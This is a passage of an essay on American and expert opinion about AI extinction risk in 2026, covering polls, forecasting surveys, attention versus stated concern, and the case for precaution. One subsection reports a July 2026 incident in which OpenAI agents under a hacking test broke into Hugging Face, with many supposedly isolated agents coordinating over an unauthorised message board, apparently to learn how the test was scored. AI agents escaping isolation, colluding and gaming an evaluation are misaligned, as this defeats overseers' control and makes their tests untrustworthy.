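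Two of his former colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote that senior employees tend to be the most worried. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

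Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their value and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. This suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, because he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up money is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. Sincere insiders have been wrong before. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

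The warnings show that some people who build AI take extinction seriously, and they come from people who see systems before the public does. But Coxon and Marks also made claims about what their colleagues believe, which a few people who volunteer their views cannot establish. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that seniority made little difference to researchers' estimates of extremely bad outcomes, which is the opposite of what Marks reports. Both could be right, because one company's staff in 2026 may differ from the whole field three years earlier. An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies would settle what they believe and test Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in the press. That claim would fit Caviola and colleagues' finding that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters under their own names.

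Individual estimates are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects two more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to step in could agree with Williams and still think extinction unlikely.

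Williams's forecast is the boldest of these and the easiest to test. Suppose an observer starts with equal trust in Williams and in a sceptic who puts the risk near zero. After three years with no regulation, no slowdown and no extinction, the observer should favour the sceptic by 77 to 23. Ten uneventful years would be much weaker evidence against Hubinger. With his figure at 10%, an observer who started with equal trust in him and the sceptic should then favour the sceptic by only about 53 to 47.

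Much of the disagreement among experts is about whether AI will soon improve itself faster and faster, the step that most alarms the people who spoke out in September. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, who were divided over whether this would happen and how dangerous it would be. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" roughly an even chance of being broadly correct.

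Researchers may now be more willing to support a slowdown. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks. Researchers could also want a slowdown to protect jobs or elections, without believing that AI is likely to kill people.

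## Artificial intelligence: what the public says, and how experts answer the same questions

By the end of September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The public therefore does not seem uninterested, contrary to what Wiener's argument predicts. It is harder to say whether the public worries more than experts do, because few surveys have asked both groups the same questions, and the results depend on what the survey measures.

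### Three years of polls

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". About 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. However, the previous question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have alarmed them. YouGov therefore asked a new sample of 1,000 citizens without that preamble, and first let them say that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten said so, but 46% were still concerned.

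Later polls used various wordings:

| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned |
| Survey of 1,110 adults | Late 2024 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% concerned |
| YouGov | Early 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
| The Argument | May to June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
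| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

The late 2024 figure, from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, suggests that concern fell after the first excitement about chatbots. In early 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general, and the result was still below the 2023 figure for AI alone. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument.

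The two September polls give much higher figures, but the warnings from Anthropic's staff are only one possible reason. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, whereas YouGov asked whether it "will" end the human race. A person can easily be concerned about the first and not the second. To measure the effect of the warnings, a pollster would have had to ask the same extinction question shortly before and after them.

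Quinnipiac did repeat a different question, about AI's effect on people's daily lives. In September, 53% of Americans thought it would do more harm than good, little changed from March. So if the warnings did make people more afraid of extinction, they had little effect on what people expected from AI day to day.

General unease about AI has also been steady since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, although AI became far more capable in that time. The share who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years changed more, rising from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

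An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center covered control of AI rather than extinction. In the poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

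Most of these polls are American. Current figures for other countries are scarce, but worry seems to be rising in Britain too. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the September warnings.

### How much a worried answer means

The polls measure *stated concern*, the worry people report when a survey names a risk and asks about it. Some people will say they are concerned about almost anything on a list. In the 2023 survey of 1,000 citizens, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction:

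| Possible cause | At least somewhat concerned (%) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 |
| World war | 66 |
| A pandemic | 53 |
| Climate change | 52 |
| Artificial intelligence | 46 |
| An act of God | 42 |
| Asteroid impact | 37 |
| A global inability to have children | 31 |
| Alien invasion | 25 |

A quarter of Americans were concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. The 46% for AI is therefore best compared with the figures for the other causes rather than with zero. AI was in the middle, well above alien invasion and well below nuclear war.

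Naming a cause also makes people more likely to say they are worried. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. Slightly more were concerned about AI alone, although anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end. That difference is within the poll's margin of error, but concern about four other causes was higher than concern about AI.

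Even so, answers about worry seem less sensitive to wording than the probabilities people give for extinction. YouGov's first two polls gave the same total despite many changes to the questionnaire. YouGov also tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned technology leaders who feared profound risks, and 60% when it also gave critics' views.

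In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The two extreme answers together made up 49%. They should make up most of the answers if people facing an unlikely disaster either panic or ignore it, as many did in McClelland's insurance experiment.

The Politico poll of 2,064 adults gave similar results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. That headline is an exaggeration, because someone who sees a moderate risk isn't necessarily terrified. The 17% is also hard to interpret, because the question was whether AI *could*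 destroy humanity, and some of these people may have been almost certain only that it is possible.

People also mean different things by a threat from AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI systems doing so on their own. Similarly, the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named malicious use as their greatest worry more often than loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but such harm need not threaten humanity.

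### Whether people believe the warnings

Colo and Pommey's theory implies that people will ignore experts who have a motive to exaggerate, and critics suspect AI companies of having such a motive. In the Politico poll, however, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Trust doesn't explain this, since Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may distrust a company in general but still believe it when it says something that could lead to regulation or lower sales. The polls show that many people can think a warning is sincere without trusting its source. They don't refute Colo and Pommey, because they don't show whether the warnings changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

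The lack of real examples to recall also seems to lower concern less for AI than for an ocean current, because fiction gives people a picture of AI causing extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its October poll, brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said that people relate to it. Even so, he worried most about a nearer danger, that self-driving trucks would take his job.

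### A growing political divide

Concern about extinction has risen mainly on one side of American politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026:

| Political group | Concerned in 2023 (%) | Concerned in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42 | 61 |
| Conservatives | 45 | 44 |

Part of the reason concern did not change in both groups is probably that AI has become a political issue. Learning more about AI should, on its own, have changed concern in both. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development and played down warnings about extinction.

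A similar change in trust had begun before the September warnings. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. The change doesn't show in the overall figure, which stayed at 46%.

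The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, in a poll taken for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Rutgers also found little difference on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict rules for AI.

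The psychological causes that Wiener describes would not produce a partisan divide, because liberals and conservatives have equally little experience of extinction and neither group would survive it. Those causes might still lower everyone's concern, but something else must explain why concern rose only among liberals.

### Experts and the public on the same scales

To compare the two groups fairly, a survey has to give them the same questions. The main results are these:

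| Question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (2024) | 51% | 15% |
| Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 (2022) | 2% | 3% |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion (2026) | 35% | 62% |

The top row comes from Pew's 2025 comparison of the public with experts who were authors and presenters at AI conferences. The experts were much less worried than the public, and 47% of them were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Yet about the same share of each group, more than half, thought the government was more likely to regulate AI too little than too much.

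Brauner and colleagues found a similar difference in Germany. They asked roughly 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate the same statements about what AI might do, in areas ranging from health care to war. Each person judged how likely each development was, how risky, how beneficial, and how good or bad overall. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, but thought the developments more likely to happen.

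The two groups also weighed risk differently. In their overall judgements, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third. Suppose that a member of the public and an expert both rate an application of AI at 60 for benefit and 60 for risk. A simple calculation of its overall value gives

*public: 60 − (1/2 × 60) = 30*

*experts: 60 − (1/3 × 60) = 40*.

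If an expert and a member of the public agreed about an application's risk, the expert would still view it more favourably. In practice the experts also rated the risks lower, which widened the difference.

These surveys cannot show that knowledge makes people calmer, because people who expect AI to be useful are more likely to make a career of it, and many experts earn their living from it. The sample of 119 is also small, and academics may see AI differently from staff at the companies that build the largest models. Rowe and Wright's warning about unmatched samples also applies, because AI experts differ from the public in age, sex and education as well as in knowledge.

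Neither survey was mainly about extinction. Pew asked about AI in daily life, which would lead most people to think of chatbots and job applications. The risks from these uses are close to routine ones, so it is unsurprising, under either the first premise or Wiener's argument, that experts worry less about them.

### The forecasts of Wave 9

In a 2026 forecasting survey, the public thought an AI disaster was less likely than AI experts and superforecasters did. The survey was Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks all three groups for forecasts about AI. It ran from 19 May to 10 June. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and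 the public 35%.

Asked when such an event would come if it happened at all, the experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62% by a half suggests that they saw about a 31% chance of the event by 2035, which is about the chance the public gave it by 2050. This comparison is rough because medians do not multiply exactly.

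Most forecasters who explained their answers expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Experts who follow these fields can think of many ways the event could happen, and over 24 years the combined chance can be large even if each one is fairly unlikely. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance by 2050, the chance of at least one happening would be about 65%. A person who thinks of only one or two would give a much lower figure.

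The $100 billion threshold may also have seemed less remote to people who know how much computer crime already costs. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. The median expert expected annual losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These totals cover many crimes, but they make a single very expensive attack easier to imagine.

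A disaster that kills 50 people is on the scale of a plane crash, so this forecast does not test Wiener's claim about ultra-rare extreme risks. It is closer to the vivid risks that, according to the first premise, alarm the public more than experts. Yet the public gave a lower probability than experts did, perhaps because no AI disaster of that size has yet become as familiar as a plane crash.

Wave 9 did ask about a catastrophe in the stricter sense, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The forecasters considered two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

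| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the forecasts, rapid progress made a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about 12 times as likely by 2030. Forecasters on both sides of the debate thought fast progress was dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would ever reach that scale, because they expected smaller ones to lead governments to impose safeguards. Their argument depends on the smaller disasters coming first, whereas Wiener feared that societies would have no chance to learn.

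The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The institute's summary gives catastrophe forecasts from experts but not from the public, so it cannot show which group considers an AI catastrophe more likely.

The 2022 tournament is still the best direct comparison for extinction. College graduates and AI experts gave almost the same median estimate, but the graduates' median depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

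### Why worry and probability point in different directions

Experts worry less than the public about AI in general but think a serious AI accident is more likely. These views are compatible because Pew asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement. An expert who expects a deadly AI accident can still be more excited than concerned if they also expect new medicines and cheaper goods.

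Nearly half of the optimists in Grace and colleagues' survey also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Pew's 15% leaves out experts who see a grave danger in AI but expect its benefits to be larger, so it is not the share of experts who think AI is dangerous.

The psychometric model offers another reason why experts and the public answer differently. AI researchers have chosen to work with the technology and understand it better than most people. Members of the public may feel that companies are imposing it on them, and that might upset them just as much even if they thought an accident was less likely.

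How worried people are also doesn't depend only on how likely they think a risk is. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. Some people may accept an end that they attribute to God, or expect it only in the distant future. Americans would appear more worried about an act of God than about AI if a pollster reported only the likelihood answers, but less worried if it reported only the concern answers. Similarly, a person who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned.

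Part of the difference may come from how people use percentages. The students in Lichtenstein and colleagues' study overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so their answers varied less than the true figures did. If the public treats AI in the same way, it will overestimate the probability of extinction and underestimate the probability of an accident that kills 50 people. That could explain why the graduates roughly matched the experts on extinction in 2022 and why the public fell so far below them on accidents in 2026. Researchers could test this by asking both groups about AI disasters of different sizes. The experts' estimates for 2050 fall from 62% for an event that kills 50 people to between 1% and 5% for one that kills 800 million. If the public's estimates fell much less steeply, they would be lower than the experts' for small disasters and higher for very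 large ones.

Wiener's claim is mainly about worry, and the surveys comparing experts' worry with the public's do not cover extinction. Members of the public who are more familiar with AI provide some indirect evidence. In 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users were not just more anxious about everything. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall.

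This pattern fits Wiener's prediction that people who know more about an extreme danger worry more about it. But young people were also twice as likely as the oldest to be concerned about AI ending humanity, and if they use AI more, age could explain much of the difference. People may also misjudge how much they know, since Rutgers found that people's actual knowledge of AI differs from what they believe they know. Experience in the technology industry made almost no difference in YouGov's survey of early 2026, where 43% of people who had ever worked in it were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Many of these workers have probably never worked on AI, so they are a poor substitute for AI researchers. A better test would be to ask the researchers Quinnipiac's question about human survival.

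## Concern compared with attention: in what sense a public is uninterested

Most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that they were concerned about AI and human survival. Wiener could still be right in a narrower sense, if people report worry when someone asks but otherwise give the danger little thought. Besides stated concern, three measures help to test this:

- *Unprompted mention* is whether people bring up the risk when the question does not name it.
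- *Relative priority* is where they place it when they have to choose between problems.
- *Costly action* is what they give up because of it, such as money, an evening at a public meeting or a vote for the candidate they would otherwise prefer.

A person can express strong concern about a risk but give it little weight in other answers and decisions. A voter may honestly say she is very concerned that AI could end humanity, yet name the price of groceries as the country's biggest problem and choose a candidate for his tax policy. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because she has to buy groceries this week and may see nothing she can do about AI.

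Some survey questions that seem to measure priority measure stated concern instead. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could agree without putting AI ahead of anything else. Likewise, people who call asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA don't have to rank it above health care.

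### What people name without a list

In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. Daily worry was less closely linked to believing that AI might cause extinction than to expecting it to do more harm than good overall. Rethink Priorities did not ask about daily worry over other problems, so 72% could be normal for a national issue.

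A list can still put ideas into people's heads. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities instead gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces and asked what was most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. The table compares the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list:

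| Cause | Named without a list (%) | Chosen from YouGov's list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58 | 38 |
| Nuclear weapons | 42 | 55 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 29 |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25 | 20 |
| Artificial intelligence | 9 | 17 |

Most of Rethink's respondents filled in all three blanks, whereas YouGov's chose about two causes on average, so most causes should have a lower figure in the right-hand column. But AI's figure there is almost twice as high. The figure for nuclear weapons is also higher, though Rethink counted answers that mentioned only "war" separately. Apparently, many people find extinction from AI plausible when they see it on a list but don't think of it themselves.

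Some people may think of extinction from AI but not mention it for fear of looking silly. The 2023 American survey allows a rough check, because respondents also guessed what others believed, and people may be franker about that. About 9% considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, while the median guess was that 13% of the population did. If people were hiding their views, the effect was probably small, and the gap could also mean that they overestimated how worried others were.

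A lack of remembered examples cannot be the only reason so few Britons named AI, because a quarter of them named cosmic events and nobody alive has seen a large asteroid impact. Most people have heard that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, which may be enough to connect asteroids with extinction. Even so, asteroids came near the bottom for worry in Friedman's survey. A question that mentions extinction measures which causes people associate with extinction, but it is a poor measure of how often they think about it.

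More Americans now associate AI with human extinction. *Existential Risk Observatory's 34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports five surveys that asked people to list three possible causes of human extinction within a century. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% by the end of August 2026. Answers such as "robots" counted as AI, but "technology" did not.

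Each survey had only 300 participants, all from an online panel, and the Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough. A reader of its previous results also objected that someone may know about the danger from AI but consider three other dangers more likely. But the rise from 7% to 34% is too large to be sampling error, and it suggests that the public does sometimes think of the danger.

### What voters put first

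Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list or mentioning any danger. *Gallup's Most Important Problem* recorded less than 0.5% of answers in its category for the advancement of computers and technology from May to July 2026, and 1% from August to October. In September, Quinnipiac found 73% of respondents concerned about AI and human survival, so at most about one concerned American in seventy would have named technology as the country's main problem.

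Climate change and the environment also received only 1% throughout those months, even though Americans have lived through heat waves and floods and 39% call climate change one of the country's most important problems. So although a score of 1% looks like the indifference Wiener described, it doesn't show that people neglect a danger *because* they have never experienced it. Gallup's question records only what people put first, so it misses a serious concern that they rank fifth.

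Election polls give such concerns more room. *EconoTimes' Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, taken from 8 to 12 October, on the issues that mattered most to their vote:

| Issue | Among the most important (%) |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85 |
| Cost of living | 84 |
| Health care | 69 |
| Iran war | 64 |
| Artificial intelligence | 35 |

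These figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three issues, but only 35% of people named AI. In the same month, the same pollster found that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The 35% includes people with any worry about AI, from jobs to electricity bills, so the share thinking of extinction must be smaller.

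When voters had to choose one top issue in *PBS News' AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for everything else. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list. Voters were already focused on the economy before the September warnings. In July, *Pew Research Center's As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that they most wanted candidates to talk about economic issues.

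Voters may also ignore AI when they vote because no candidate offers the AI policy they want. In another July result, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. These adults have little reason to base their vote on AI, however worried they are.

People have been more willing to act on one part of AI, the data centres that run it. According to EconoTimes, 72% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll opposed building one in their community, and Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, against 47% for the situation in Iran. *CBS News' Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed having one nearby. In the Ohio Senate race, opponents of local data centres voted for the winner, Sherrod Brown, according to CBS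 News exit polls (2026). But Brown also led among younger voters and people unhappy with the economy, so the exit polls don't show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

Opposition to a data centre is poor evidence of fear of extinction, because neighbours have other reasons to object, such as noise and the price of electricity. But it does show that Americans will treat AI as a political issue when it affects where they live. Americans express concern about extinction from AI when asked, so they are close to uninterested only in the sense that they rank it low among their priorities.

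### Whether people can worry about only so much

One explanation for the low ranking is the *finite pool of worry*, the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Weber discussed it in her 2006 article on global warming, with evidence from Argentine farmers who worried less about the climate as they worried more about politics. If the hypothesis is right, inflation and a war could reduce concern about AI even if nobody thought AI had become safer.

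COVID-19 was a much larger test because it suddenly preoccupied almost everyone. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Sisco, Weber and colleagues later measured worry and attention separately. People discussed climate change less as they discussed the pandemic more, but those who worried more about the pandemic did not worry less about the climate.

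The American polls fit the idea of a finite pool of attention better than that of a finite pool of worry. People can tell a pollster that they are very concerned about nuclear war, prices and AI all at once. But only one problem can be the most important, so AI can rise in a ranking of the most important problems only if another problem falls.

The same hypothesis underlies a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some critics say that warnings of extinction distract the public from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and the rest were British. The researchers randomly assigned them to read five news headlines with short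 introductions about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in the subject they read about.

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment,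 which was larger.

People in all groups thought AI more likely to cause present harms than extinction. Surprisingly, they rated the *impact* of the two about equally, although the question asked them to suppose that each had happened. Mass numbing would produce this result, but so would a ten-point scale, because a person who has already given misinformation a nine can rate extinction only one point higher.

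The experiments measured what people thought minutes after reading a few headlines. Some participants also had to rank possible outcomes, but the main results are ratings, which let a person call every danger serious. Governments have limited money and staff, so they have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals but leaves open whether it diverts funding and regulators' time.

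### What moves people's attention

Campaigners who want the public to demand regulation would benefit from knowing which warnings work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This made people compare the messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them call every message compelling.

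Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. Their experiment did not test these explanations, and an appealing message may not lead to action. In their focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but seldom saw politics as the answer, because many felt it was up to them to retrain.

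The ranking also shows only that people found other messages more compelling, so a warning about extinction might still move them if they heard it alone. Each theme had only three messages, and one badly received message pulled down the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise people, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that works.

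*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

Internet searches are evidence of what people look for without prompting from a pollster. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. This one death, of a kind any parent could imagine, seems to have raised public interest in regulation more than years of expert warnings did.

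An hour-long event about extinction can change people's views, at least for an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

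The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from broad bands and the median moved up by one band. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. One would expect this if the arguments are persuasive at first hearing and the experts had heard them before, but the expert group is too small to support a firmer conclusion.

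The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were paying attention before Soares began. Some may also have given higher answers to be polite, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and they did not survey the audience again weeks later, when other concerns would have had time to return.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in made the danger easier to picture

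In July 2026 people got a real example of AI agents escaping human control. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

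If people worry little because few examples come to mind, an incident like this should make them think of the danger more often. But it was an imperfect example, because nobody died and a break-in at a technology company looks much like ordinary computer crime. Some people may have remembered it as another hack.

Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed came on 8 September, after the Existential Risk Observatory had published its figure of 34%, so they cannot explain the rise from 24%. The Observatory suggests that the cause may have been faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", together with the media attention both received.

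But the share naming AI had already risen by nine points in the 20 months before the previous survey, in December 2025. At the same pace it would have reached about 28% by August, six points below the actual result. Samples of 300 people can easily differ by that much through chance. The break-in may have sped up the trend, but these figures are not enough to show that it did.

Gallup's monthly series is better timed. The July survey ran from the 1st to the 19th, so many respondents probably answered before they had heard of the break-in (Gallup, 2026). The share naming technology as the country's main problem rose from under 0.5% in July to 1% in August, before the warnings, but because of rounding this could be a change from 0.4% to 0.5%. The share was still 1% in September and October, so the experts' warnings had no visible effect on it either.

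Quinnipiac's question about AI in daily life also gave much the same result in March and September, before and after both events. The high figures for fear of extinction in September come from questions that the pollsters had not asked before July, so the break-in, the warnings or the wording could explain them.

Asking the Observatory's open question again would help separate the effects of the two events. A share well above 34% would suggest that the warnings, or something later, had raised it. A share close to 34% would suggest that the warnings mainly reached people who already had AI in mind.

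## Whose judgement should guide precaution

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction from AI, but few put AI first when they vote. A government that waited for voters to demand precautions might therefore wait a long time. The fourth premise is that it should not wait, and Wiener's main reason concerns how societies learn.

### Learning from mistakes

Governments usually improve safety rules after seeing what goes wrong. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, gives the example of car airbags, which saved adults but killed children. The remedy was to move children to the back seat and introduce airbags that adjust to the person in front of them. Wiener wants governments to plan for such corrections, for instance by reviewing the science behind a rule every five or ten years.

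Learning from mistakes works only if society survives them. Engineers can fix a fault after it kills 300 people, but not if it kills everyone. Wiener therefore thinks that the case for precaution is strongest for extreme global risks, and that governments can still handle regional catastrophes by combining prevention with learning.

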